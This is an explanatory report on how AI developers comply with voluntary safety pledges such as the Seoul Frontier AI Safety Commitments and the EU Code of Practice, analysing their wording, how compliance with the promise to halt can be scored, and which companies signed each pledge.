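# How AI developers comply with voluntary international safety commitments

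## What AI companies have promised governments

Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made a series of voluntary public safety promises to governments. They have promised to test their models before release, guard them against theft, publish what the models can and cannot do, and help users recognise AI-generated content. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves. The Seoul commitments now have 20 signatories and are the main international pledge of their kind.

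### Pledges, laws, contracts and treaties

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to act in a stated way, made without any law requiring it. A law binds every company it covers, including those that objected to it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Contracts are also voluntary, but the parties exchange something of value, and either can sue if the other fails to deliver. Treaties bind states and usually reach companies only once a state has passed a law to carry them out. When a company breaks a pledge, the government that received it normally cannot fine or sue the company, though it can complain publicly or legislate.

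Officials had legislation in mind from the start. Eight companies joined the first American pledge in September 2023, two months after seven others had made it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and announced that the administration was drafting an executive order. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly said that the Seoul commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected a more immediate benefit, that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

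The EU Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary pledge already backed by law. The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of general-purpose AI models, and a provider can show that it meets them by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, place no duties on companies that refuse them.

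A pledge is multilateral if companies make it to more than one government, or if more than one government convenes it. The British and South Korean governments jointly convened the Seoul commitments. The American pledge of July 2023 is national. US officials had consulted 20 other governments about it, according to the archived announcement in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but the companies made it only to the US administration. The difference matters for follow-up, because a single government can ask the companies what they have done, while governments that receive a pledge together may each leave the asking to the others.

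Two of the pledges don't fit this division well. The 2024 accord on AI in elections was convened by the Munich Security Conference, a yearly forum on security policy, rather than by a government. The New Delhi commitments of 2026 came out of an international summit and include foreign companies, but the Indian government announced them.

The Seoul summit also produced two documents that are easy to confuse with the companies' safety commitments. One is a ministerial statement in which 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The other is a broader promise about research, investment and fair access to AI, which 14 companies made on the same day, 22 May 2024, and which is preserved in "placeholder".

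Eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, joined both the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) and the safety commitments.

### The terms in the pledges

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because this threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, the commitments may not cover new models from a signatory that falls behind.

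A safety framework is a company's published document on how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its models, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. The core of a framework is the threshold, the level of risk or capability at which the company says a model would be intolerable unless the risk is reduced. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives the example that a company might aim not to deploy a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. Because that is still vague, the paper recommends tying each threshold to observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. It also acknowledges that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to catch every risk this way.

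Once a company has a framework, it tests a model for dangerous capabilities and compares the results with its thresholds. If the model comes too close to a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security around its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It then estimates the remaining risk and goes ahead only if that risk is below the threshold.

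A model card, also called a system card, is a document that a company publishes with a model to report the model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. It covers one model, whereas a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. Several pledges cover such reports under other names. The G7 code, for instance, calls for "transparency reports" on all significant new releases. These reports should include the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

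### The main pledges by date

| Date | Pledge | Convened by | Signed by | Main promises | Checking built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments (national) | US government | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect model weights, report capabilities and limits | None |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 governments | No fixed list; organisations may endorse it | 11 actions on risk, security and transparency | None at first; voluntary reports to the OECD since 2025 |
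| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | UK government | No signatures; 10 company names among the participants | Work with governments on testing models before and after release | None for the promise itself; a new UK institute to test models |
| 16 February 2024 | Munich accord on AI in elections | Munich Security Conference | 20 companies at launch, later 27 | Eight steps against deceptive election content, through 2024 | None |
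| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at first, 20 since February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; halt in the extreme case | No outside check; companies report publicly |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | European Commission | 21 companies in full and xAI in part, as of September 2026 | Measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | Yes, through the AI Act |
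| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | Indian government | Frontier AI companies and Indian developers | Evidence on real-world AI use; multilingual evaluations | Participants generate the evidence themselves |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord (national) | US government | 6 companies | Internal controls and a board committee | An external auditor |

The number of signatories to these commitments has grown since they were announced. Apple became the sixteenth company to join the White House commitments, a year after the first seven (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The British government added companies to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, according to the update log of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and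 the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. The Munich accord began with 20 companies, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), and the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27.

The list of signatories to the EU's AI code has become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, while the European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026.

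Bletchley is the least formal entry because nobody signed anything there. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gives the host's summary of the session, and the ten company names include both Google and Google DeepMind. For New Delhi, the date and the two subjects come from the minister's announcement, as reported in PTI's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). The Associated Press described the latest American accord in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

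None of the 2023 and 2024 pledges assigned an outside body to check compliance when companies made them. The G7 governments came closest by undertaking to develop monitoring tools, according to the text archived in AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). They later turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies choose whether to take part and write their own reports.

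### Four ways of falling short

A company can decline to sign, as Meta did with the EU Code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Declining breaks no promise, so a study that looks only at signatories will miss it. Meta's refusal doesn't show that it opposes pledges in general, since it had joined both the White House and Seoul commitments.

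The public list also shows when a company has signed only part of the EU Code, which has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Elon Musk's xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

Partial compliance is harder to establish because it requires evidence of what a company did after it signed. Four major developers agreed around the Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. This evidence is second-hand and describes one moment, less than six months after the summit. The companies could also reasonably dispute that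 they broke a promise, because the official UK government summary says they "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and no named company promises there to hand over a model before release.

Finally, a company can change its promise later. The Seoul signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the change and their reasons. Suppose a company's first framework rules out releasing any model above a certain threshold, and a later version replaces that rule with case-by-case review. Every model the company releases may then comply with the version in force at the time, even though the company has withdrawn its original promise. If it publicly explained the revision, it has also followed the Seoul text on that point. Outsiders can detect the change only by comparing the new version with a saved copy of the old one.

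## How the wording decides what counts as compliance

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but checking whether it assesses its models carefully or spends enough on safety is much harder because that work happens inside the company. The Seoul commitments contain both kinds of promise, sometimes in the same paragraph, so a verdict on compliance depends on which sentences the assessor checks and how strictly.

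The text, archived by AGORA, has an opening statement and eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V deal with managing risks, paragraph VI with responsibility inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII with openness to outsiders.

| Part | What signatories promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Publish a safety framework by the next summit; follow current best practices | Whether a framework appeared, and when; some of the practices |
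| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | Only the assessments that the company publishes |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, and monitor whether models breach them | The thresholds and the explanation, but not the monitoring |
| III | Describe how the company will choose and apply safeguards | The description, but not whether the safeguards work |
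| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold; halt if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it | The process on paper, but rarely a halt or a failure to halt |
| V | Continually invest in the ability to do all of this | Almost nothing |
| VI | Follow paragraphs I to V; assign roles and sufficient resources | Named roles, but not whether the resources suffice |
| VII | Report publicly on paragraphs I to VI, with exceptions | Whether a report exists, but not whether its omissions are justified |
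| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | Whether an explanation exists |

### Documents and conduct

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to test because it had a deadline and anyone can check a company's website for the framework. The deadline was the Paris summit, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), written shortly beforehand, dates to 10–11 February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published framework.

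Even here, the 2024 text leaves room for dispute. It sets no separate deadline for the four late signatories, which joined only three days before the summit opened. It also leaves open whether a document without thresholds, for example, counts as an incomplete framework or as no framework.

A reader can partly test compliance on thresholds by checking whether a framework contains them, whether the company explains how it chose them, and whether it gives examples of intolerable situations. But signatories "will" set thresholds, whereas the explanation and examples "should" accompany them. A company that published thresholds without either could claim that it had kept its promise and skipped only a recommendation.

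The text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to assess this. If the threshold is "significant help" to a novice making a biological weapon, only the company can say what counts as significant. If the threshold is a specific success rate in a specific laboratory exercise, anyone with access to the model and the means to run the exercise could check the result.

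Companies may also base thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so two companies' thresholds may not be comparable. When the companies signed, Tech Monitor noted that nobody had agreed on a common, precise definition. Under Paragraph II, thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, but the shared thresholds that governments promised at the same summit did not exist yet.

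The promises about conduct are much harder to test, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that assesses its models thoroughly but publishes nothing from one that assesses nothing. Paragraph V is the extreme case because its promise to "continually invest" specifies no amount, starting level or period. A company that halved its safety budget would still be investing, and only one that stopped spending altogether would clearly break the promise.

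*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same difficulty with the American national pledge, which lacked "decidable criteria" for whether a company had done enough. The study split the pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators before scoring the companies. It recommends that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it, both of which Paragraph V lacks.

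The study of the White House commitments bears directly on Seoul, because the Seoul opening statement lists eight "current best practices" that match those commitments item for item. They include red-teaming, protection of model weights and labelling of AI-generated content. Companies that signed both pledges therefore made much the same promises to the US government and at an international summit.

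A company's silence should count against it more under the Seoul pledge than under the White House one. As Wang and colleagues point out, the White House signatories promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything about them. Seoul signatories promised in paragraph VII to be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI. If a Seoul signatory publishes nothing about its risk assessments, it may still have made them, but its silence suggests a breach of paragraph VII unless an exception applies.

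### What the qualifiers allow

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, grade policy wording by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. Only a demand makes the action unavoidable. They found no demands in OpenAI's framework. The Seoul text has none by this standard either, because nobody can compel a signatory to act. Its firmest sentences are requests, and its qualifiers weaken some of these to little more than permission.

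The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. In paragraph I, it qualifies the commitment to assess risks before and during training, but not the commitment to assess them before deployment. A company that tests only its finished models can therefore say that earlier testing was not appropriate. That could leave a gap, because someone could steal a model, or staff could use it internally, before the company tests it for release.

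The same phrase applies to the use of evaluation results, to home governments' input on thresholds, and to the private sharing of information that a company withholds from the public, so the company decides what is appropriate in each case.

"Home government" means only the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, so Zhipu would consult Beijing and Anthropic would consult Washington. Most signatories are based outside the UK and South Korea, whose governments convened the pledge. Those governments therefore have no special claim to see what these signatories keep private, although a company may choose to treat them as "trusted actors".

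Paragraph VII makes an exception where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but only if the harm from disclosure is "disproportionate to the societal benefit". This test is sensible in principle. For example, a company shouldn't publish a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen, because it could help an attacker. But the company applies the test itself, and outsiders can't check its judgment without seeing the withheld information. They therefore can't tell whether a missing result is dangerous to publish, embarrassing, or nonexistent.

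In Paragraph VIII, signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking that companies follow their plans. The paragraph is easy to misread, and Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, takes it to mean that outsiders "should be engaged" in this work. Under the actual wording, a company that involves nobody complies if it says so, but one that consults dozens of experts without ever publishing an account of it does not.

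The clause saying that approaches "may evolve" is broader than any of these. It covers companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which on a literal reading includes the promise to halt. A company could then drop that promise, publish its reasons, and still claim to be working towards the three outcomes. The literal reading seems stronger because the clause names all eight paragraphs and makes no exception for the halt, though one can argue that a halt is a commitment rather than an approach, since the text says that organisations "commit" to it. The text sets no standard for the quality of the published reasons, and nobody has to approve them.

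### Which models the promises cover

All of this applies only to frontier models, and the definition leaves it unclear which models those are. It doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", which capabilities to compare, or whether to compare them when training starts or at release. A signatory that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to assess, report or halt. It could even argue that it doesn't need a safety framework, since the framework is meant to show how a company handles its frontier models.

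The wording does not rule out this argument, but the company would have to concede publicly that its products are behind. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the company's decision to sign.

The White House had already tried two definitions of the models its pledge covered. As Wang and colleagues describe, the July 2023 version covered models more powerful than the industry frontier at that time. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. The revised wording better suits a group of companies with unequal capabilities, because a company that trails the leaders must still apply the promises whenever it surpasses its own best model. The Seoul text went back to a comparison with the whole industry.

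### Scoring the promise to halt

The promise to halt, in paragraph IV, is the most far-reaching in the Seoul text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it "a strong pre-commitment" that puts prevention ahead of commercial pressure. Giving up a model is a strong consequence, but the trigger for it is much weaker. The company chooses the threshold, estimates the risk and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so it largely controls whether it ever has to halt. An outsider who sees a model released cannot tell whether the risk was below the threshold, and a company that did abandon a model might not disclose it.

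What outsiders can score is the framework in which the company repeats the promise. Paragraph IV breaks down into three indicators:

- **Process:** does the framework state what the company will do when a model meets or exceeds a threshold?
- **Continuation:** does it permit further development and deployment only if the company assesses that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold?
- **Halt:** does it rule out developing or deploying the model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold?

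Three invented frameworks differ in their rules for stopping work. In the firm one, a safety committee reviews every model that reaches a threshold, and the company abandons the model unless the committee finds the remaining risk below that threshold. The second framework is identical, except that the company may proceed anyway if a competitor has already released a comparable model without equivalent safeguards. The third, discretionary framework has the same committee review, but senior managers then weigh the remaining risk against the benefits and "may consider" stopping.

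The table shows their scores under three methods. The first requires a clear yes on every indicator, the second gives credit for each clear yes, and the third also gives half a mark for a hedged promise.

| Framework | Process | Continuation | Halt | All three required | Share of clear yeses | With half marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complies | 100% | 100% |
| Competitor exception | Yes | Yes | Hedged | Fails | 67% | 83% |
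| Discretionary | Yes | No | Hedged | Fails | 33% | 50% |

Someone who requires all three indicators would report that one company in three complies, while someone who gives half marks would report an average score of 78%. They would reach these different results from the same three documents, even if they agreed on every entry in the indicator columns.

Assessors might also disagree on the entries. The framework with the competitor exception gets a yes for continuation because the exception appears only in its halt rule. But the exception lets the company continue when the remaining risk is above the threshold, which the continuation rule forbids. An assessor who marks continuation as hedged for this reason would cut the framework's share of clear yeses from 67% to 33%, the same as the discretionary framework's.

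The score also depends on the weights. If the halt rule counted for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, the original 67% would become 50%. Equal weights are hard to defend here, because a company can easily describe a review process and loses nothing by doing so.

Published assessments show the same spread. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled all components of the Seoul commitment. It also gave letter grades, but only six companies received an F, so at least four of the ten earned a higher grade.

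*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit on every criterion, using a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%, and weights the criteria by importance. It marks "we may consider" lower than "we will". None of the twelve companies assessed scored above 50% on promises to pause development.

Requiring all three indicators is the better way to judge whether a company's framework promises everything the company agreed to. Paragraph IV has no exception for competitors, so a framework that includes one falls short, which isn't clear from a score of 83%. Partial credit is more useful for comparing companies or tracking one company over time, because a strict test would show no change if the discretionary framework improved until it lacked only an unconditional halt.

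Neither method would catch a threshold that is far too high. The firm framework would keep its perfect score even if no model could plausibly reach its threshold. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) deals with this by grading separately whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can get assurance on both points. These three categories correspond roughly to the three Seoul outcomes. The scoring of paragraph IV above establishes only what the company has put in writing, so it answers none of these questions fully.

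### Was the loose wording justified?

The best argument for flexible wording is that nobody knew enough in 2024 to write precise rules. If the governments had fixed a particular test as the threshold, and that test later proved a poor measure of danger, companies might have had to halt harmless models and been free to release dangerous ones. In the UK government's announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Gillian Hadfield, a law and technology scholar at the University of Toronto, also praised the flexibility to adapt as AI changed.

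Flexible wording may also have attracted more companies. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, stressed in the same announcement that companies from so many parts of the world had agreed to "the same commitments". Competitors in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates would probably not have accepted one detailed set of thresholds in May 2024, when their governments had none in common. Meta's refusal to sign the later, more detailed EU Code gives this some support. But the Code is also tied to a law, which may have deterred Meta more than the detail did.

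Exceptions for competitors can be defended in a similar way. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a company that holds back may lose business while doing little to reduce the total risk. Stelling and colleagues report this concern, along with the reply that when companies measure their risk against their rivals', each company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to lower theirs. The unconditional wording of paragraph IV avoids this problem in principle, but only for companies that copy it into their frameworks unchanged.

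The first argument against loose wording is that it makes compliance hard for outsiders to judge. If a company may decide what is appropriate, which models count and whether disclosure would do too much harm, critics can rarely prove a breach, and a company that has kept its promises has trouble proving it. Companies can advertise that they signed whether or not they comply. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

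Immature science also justifies only some of the vagueness. It is a good reason for flexible thresholds and safeguards (paragraphs II and III), but it has little bearing on whether a company can name the outside experts it consulted, or say who is responsible for safety and how many people work on it. The frameworks that companies later wrote support this distinction. Stelling and colleagues calculated that an imaginary company adopting the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 75% on governance, which includes oversight, audit and assigned responsibility, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that AI companies can borrow existing governance practices from industries such as banking and aviation, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

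The governments could therefore have written the organisational promises more tightly without waiting for better science. Instead of promising to "continually invest", for example, signatories could have agreed to publish each year how many staff and how much computing power they devote to assessing risks. For paragraph VIII, they could have agreed to list the outside bodies that tested each frontier model before release, or state that there were none. Some companies might have refused to sign on those terms, which would have made the list of signatories shorter but more informative.

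## Who signs, and who signs only in part

The Seoul text does not let companies sign only some of its eight paragraphs. A company that objects to one must either decline to sign or sign all eight and neglect that one. MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out* reported that the European Commission confirmed in July 2025 that companies could adhere to parts of the EU Code of Practice. A company's reservations about the Code can therefore appear on a public list, whereas its reservations about the Seoul text become visible only later, if at all, in what it fails to do.

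To join the Code, according to the European Commission's FAQ, someone senior enough to bind the company signs a form and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. There is no deadline for signing, and a company can withdraw at any time. If the text changes, the company must decide whether to sign the new version.

A company that signs the GPAI Code of Practice may not yet comply with all of it. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing only as a signal of "intent to adhere". The AI Office also said it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken the Code if they needed time to put every measure in place.

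### What the three chapters cover

Under the transparency chapter, a company documents each model on a standard form. The copyright chapter is mostly about web crawlers, the programs that collect training material from websites. According to a summary by the law firm Kennedys, signatories agree to use crawlers that obey machine-readable instructions from rights holders, take technical steps to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected work, and name a contact for complaints. Both chapters are meant for every provider of general-purpose models.

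The safety and security chapter applies only to providers whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which in practice means the most advanced models. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that there are 5 to 15 such companies worldwide. The chapter contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments, and the other two chapters contain one each.

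xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, therefore accepted one chapter in three but ten commitments in twelve. Neither fraction says much about how demanding its promise is. A developer that trains on large amounts of web data might find the single copyright commitment more expensive than several of the safety ones.

Providers without such advanced models may also sign the safety chapter if they specify which models they will apply it to, but the public list doesn't record which of them have done so. The 21 signatories are therefore "full" only in that they have stated no opt-out, and most of them probably have no model that the safety chapter was written for.

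Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the Code. A non-signatory must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them to the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about its measures. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the easier way to prove compliance for that chapter only.

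These advantages put some pressure on companies to sign. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Meta declined without breaking any rule, so "forcing" is too strong. But refusing the Code means extra work for a company that sells models in Europe.

Signatories also take part in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, where the AI Office explained that companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a company consider how much risk its model adds beyond that from models already available, so they resemble the exceptions for competitors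 in some safety frameworks. No one is responsible for interpreting the Seoul text in this way.

### Why the count fell from 26 to 21

The two published totals for the Code, about 26 signatories in August 2025 and 21 in September 2026, were both right at the time. A printout of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 4 August 2025, lists 26 names and mentions xAI in a separate sentence below them. The August press figure matches that list, which doesn't include xAI.

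A later copy of the Commission's page has 28 names. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and the French software company LINAGORA had joined, and an entry for re-inventa had replaced the one for Re-AuditIA. The copy stored on 1 August 2026 has 21 names. AI Studio Delta had joined, but eight small organisations were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

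It is not clear why they left the list. They may have withdrawn, but the Commission names only signatories that agree to be named, so an organisation could disappear from the list without withdrawing. Some may also have closed, or decided that the Code didn't apply to them.

All the changes were among companies that few people would call frontier developers, so the fall doesn't indicate a retreat by leading developers. None of the eight had joined the Seoul commitments. Every Seoul signatory on the first list was still listed in September 2026, and no other Seoul signatory had been added.

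### What xAI and Meta objected to

xAI explained its choice when it announced it. In the statement that Reuters quoted, the company said that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Since part of its complaint was about the law itself, leaving out two chapters could not fully answer it. xAI still owes the transparency and copyright duties in the AI Act.

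Meta rejected the whole Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also shared the worry of several European companies that the rules would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. That doesn't refute Kaplan, because a code can be adequate for this purpose and still go beyond what the law requires, which was Meta's complaint. But his statement doesn't explain why Meta also refused the safety chapter, which it could have signed alone, as xAI did.

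Other companies had similar complaints and signed anyway. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe, according to Euronews, but Google signed all three chapters. A company that signs in full may still disagree with parts of the text but accept them for an easier route to compliance.

Meta did agree in July 2026 to sign a separate European code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Reinisch, a Meta vice-president, presented the decision as consistent with an approach to labelling that the company had announced in February 2024. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* also named Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. The labelling code is designed to allow partial signing. It has one section for companies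 that provide AI systems and another for those that use them, and the European Commission invited organisations to sign whichever sections applied to them. A partial signature of this code may therefore mean only that the other section was irrelevant to the signatory. That explanation does not fit xAI's partial signature, because the two chapters it left unsigned were written for every provider.

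Meta was still refusing to sign the main Code in October 2026, when it released new models. It intends to keep the most capable one, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. It published the weights of a less advanced model, Muse Spark Open, which the Dutch company Nebius hosts. This difference affects what Meta must document, because a genuinely free and open model is exempt from some of the AI Act's documentation requirements, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, however open their licence.

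### The Seoul signatories and the Code

Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had signed the Code in full by September 2026, xAI had signed in part, and eleven had not signed. Those eleven did not necessarily all refuse, because the AI Act applies to a company outside the EU only if it places a model on the EU market or otherwise falls within the Act's reach, and not all of the eleven clearly do. The Code is probably relevant to several of them because they publish model weights that anyone can download, including people in the EU. The last column of the table is a judgment based on each company's known products, not a legal finding.

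| Seoul signatory | Base | EU Code, September 2026 | Is the Code relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | United States | Signed in full | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Signed in full | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | Signed in full | Yes |
| xAI | United States | Safety and security chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Refused | Yes |
| Nvidia | United States | Not signed | Probably; publishes the Nemotron models |
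| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Not signed | Probably; publishes the Falcon models |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Not signed | Probably; has published the Jais models |
| Zhipu | China | Not signed | Probably; publishes the GLM models |
| MiniMax | China | Not signed | Probably; publishes model weights |
| 01.ai | China | Not signed | Probably; has published the Yi models |
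| Naver | South Korea | Not signed | Possibly; its main market is South Korea |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Not signed | Unclear; sells phones in the EU but relies partly on Google's models |
| Inflection AI | United States | Not signed | Unclear |
| Magic | United States | Not signed | Unclear; concentrates on coding models |

Eight of the 20 companies (40%) have signed the Code in full, or eight of 16 (50%) if the four possible or unclear cases are left out. The Code's safety chapter is the part closest in subject to the Seoul commitments. Counting every company that signed that chapter adds xAI, which raises the total to nine of 16.

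The two groups differ more clearly in geography than in these percentages. All eight full signatories are American, Canadian or French. None of the seven Seoul signatories from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates has joined. They may do less business in Europe, dislike the Code, or have little fear of European regulators, but the list isn't enough to tell which.

Thirteen of the Code's 21 full signatories never joined the Seoul commitments, which have a similar number of signatories. Most of the thirteen are smaller European companies, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias.

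### Chinese developers

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai are the only Chinese companies among the Seoul signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models compete with theirs, are on neither the Seoul list nor the EU list, and neither are Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. A study of Seoul signatories therefore leaves out some of China's largest developers.

These companies have made safety commitments elsewhere. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with official backing, published its own AI safety commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the first 17 companies to sign. The commitments include testing models for safety, protecting data and being open about what models can and cannot do, so they overlap with the practices listed in the Seoul opening statement.

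The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge differ mainly in who receives them. Seoul signatories made their commitments before the British and South Korean governments and can expect questions from abroad. The Chinese pledge is domestic, so a foreign government has no particular standing to ask DeepSeek whether it has kept the pledge. Foreign researchers can still compare the pledge with what DeepSeek publishes.

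DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish model weights that people in the EU can download. Like the Chinese companies in the table, they may have duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign anything.

### Choosing among the newer pledges

Two pledges from late 2026 show that companies decide separately whether to sign each one. The first is the White House accord of September, a national agreement of fewer than 400 words. According to The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, the leaders of Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Microsoft did not.

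The second, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is multilateral. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies agreed to it on 9 November. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The call sets no shared risk limits. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) names all ten companies, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is among them.

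All the companies in the next table had already joined the Seoul commitments.

| Company | EU Code | White House accord, September 2026 (national) | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In full | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | In full | Yes | Yes |
| Google | In full | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | In full | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | In full | No | Yes |
| xAI | In part | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
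| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |

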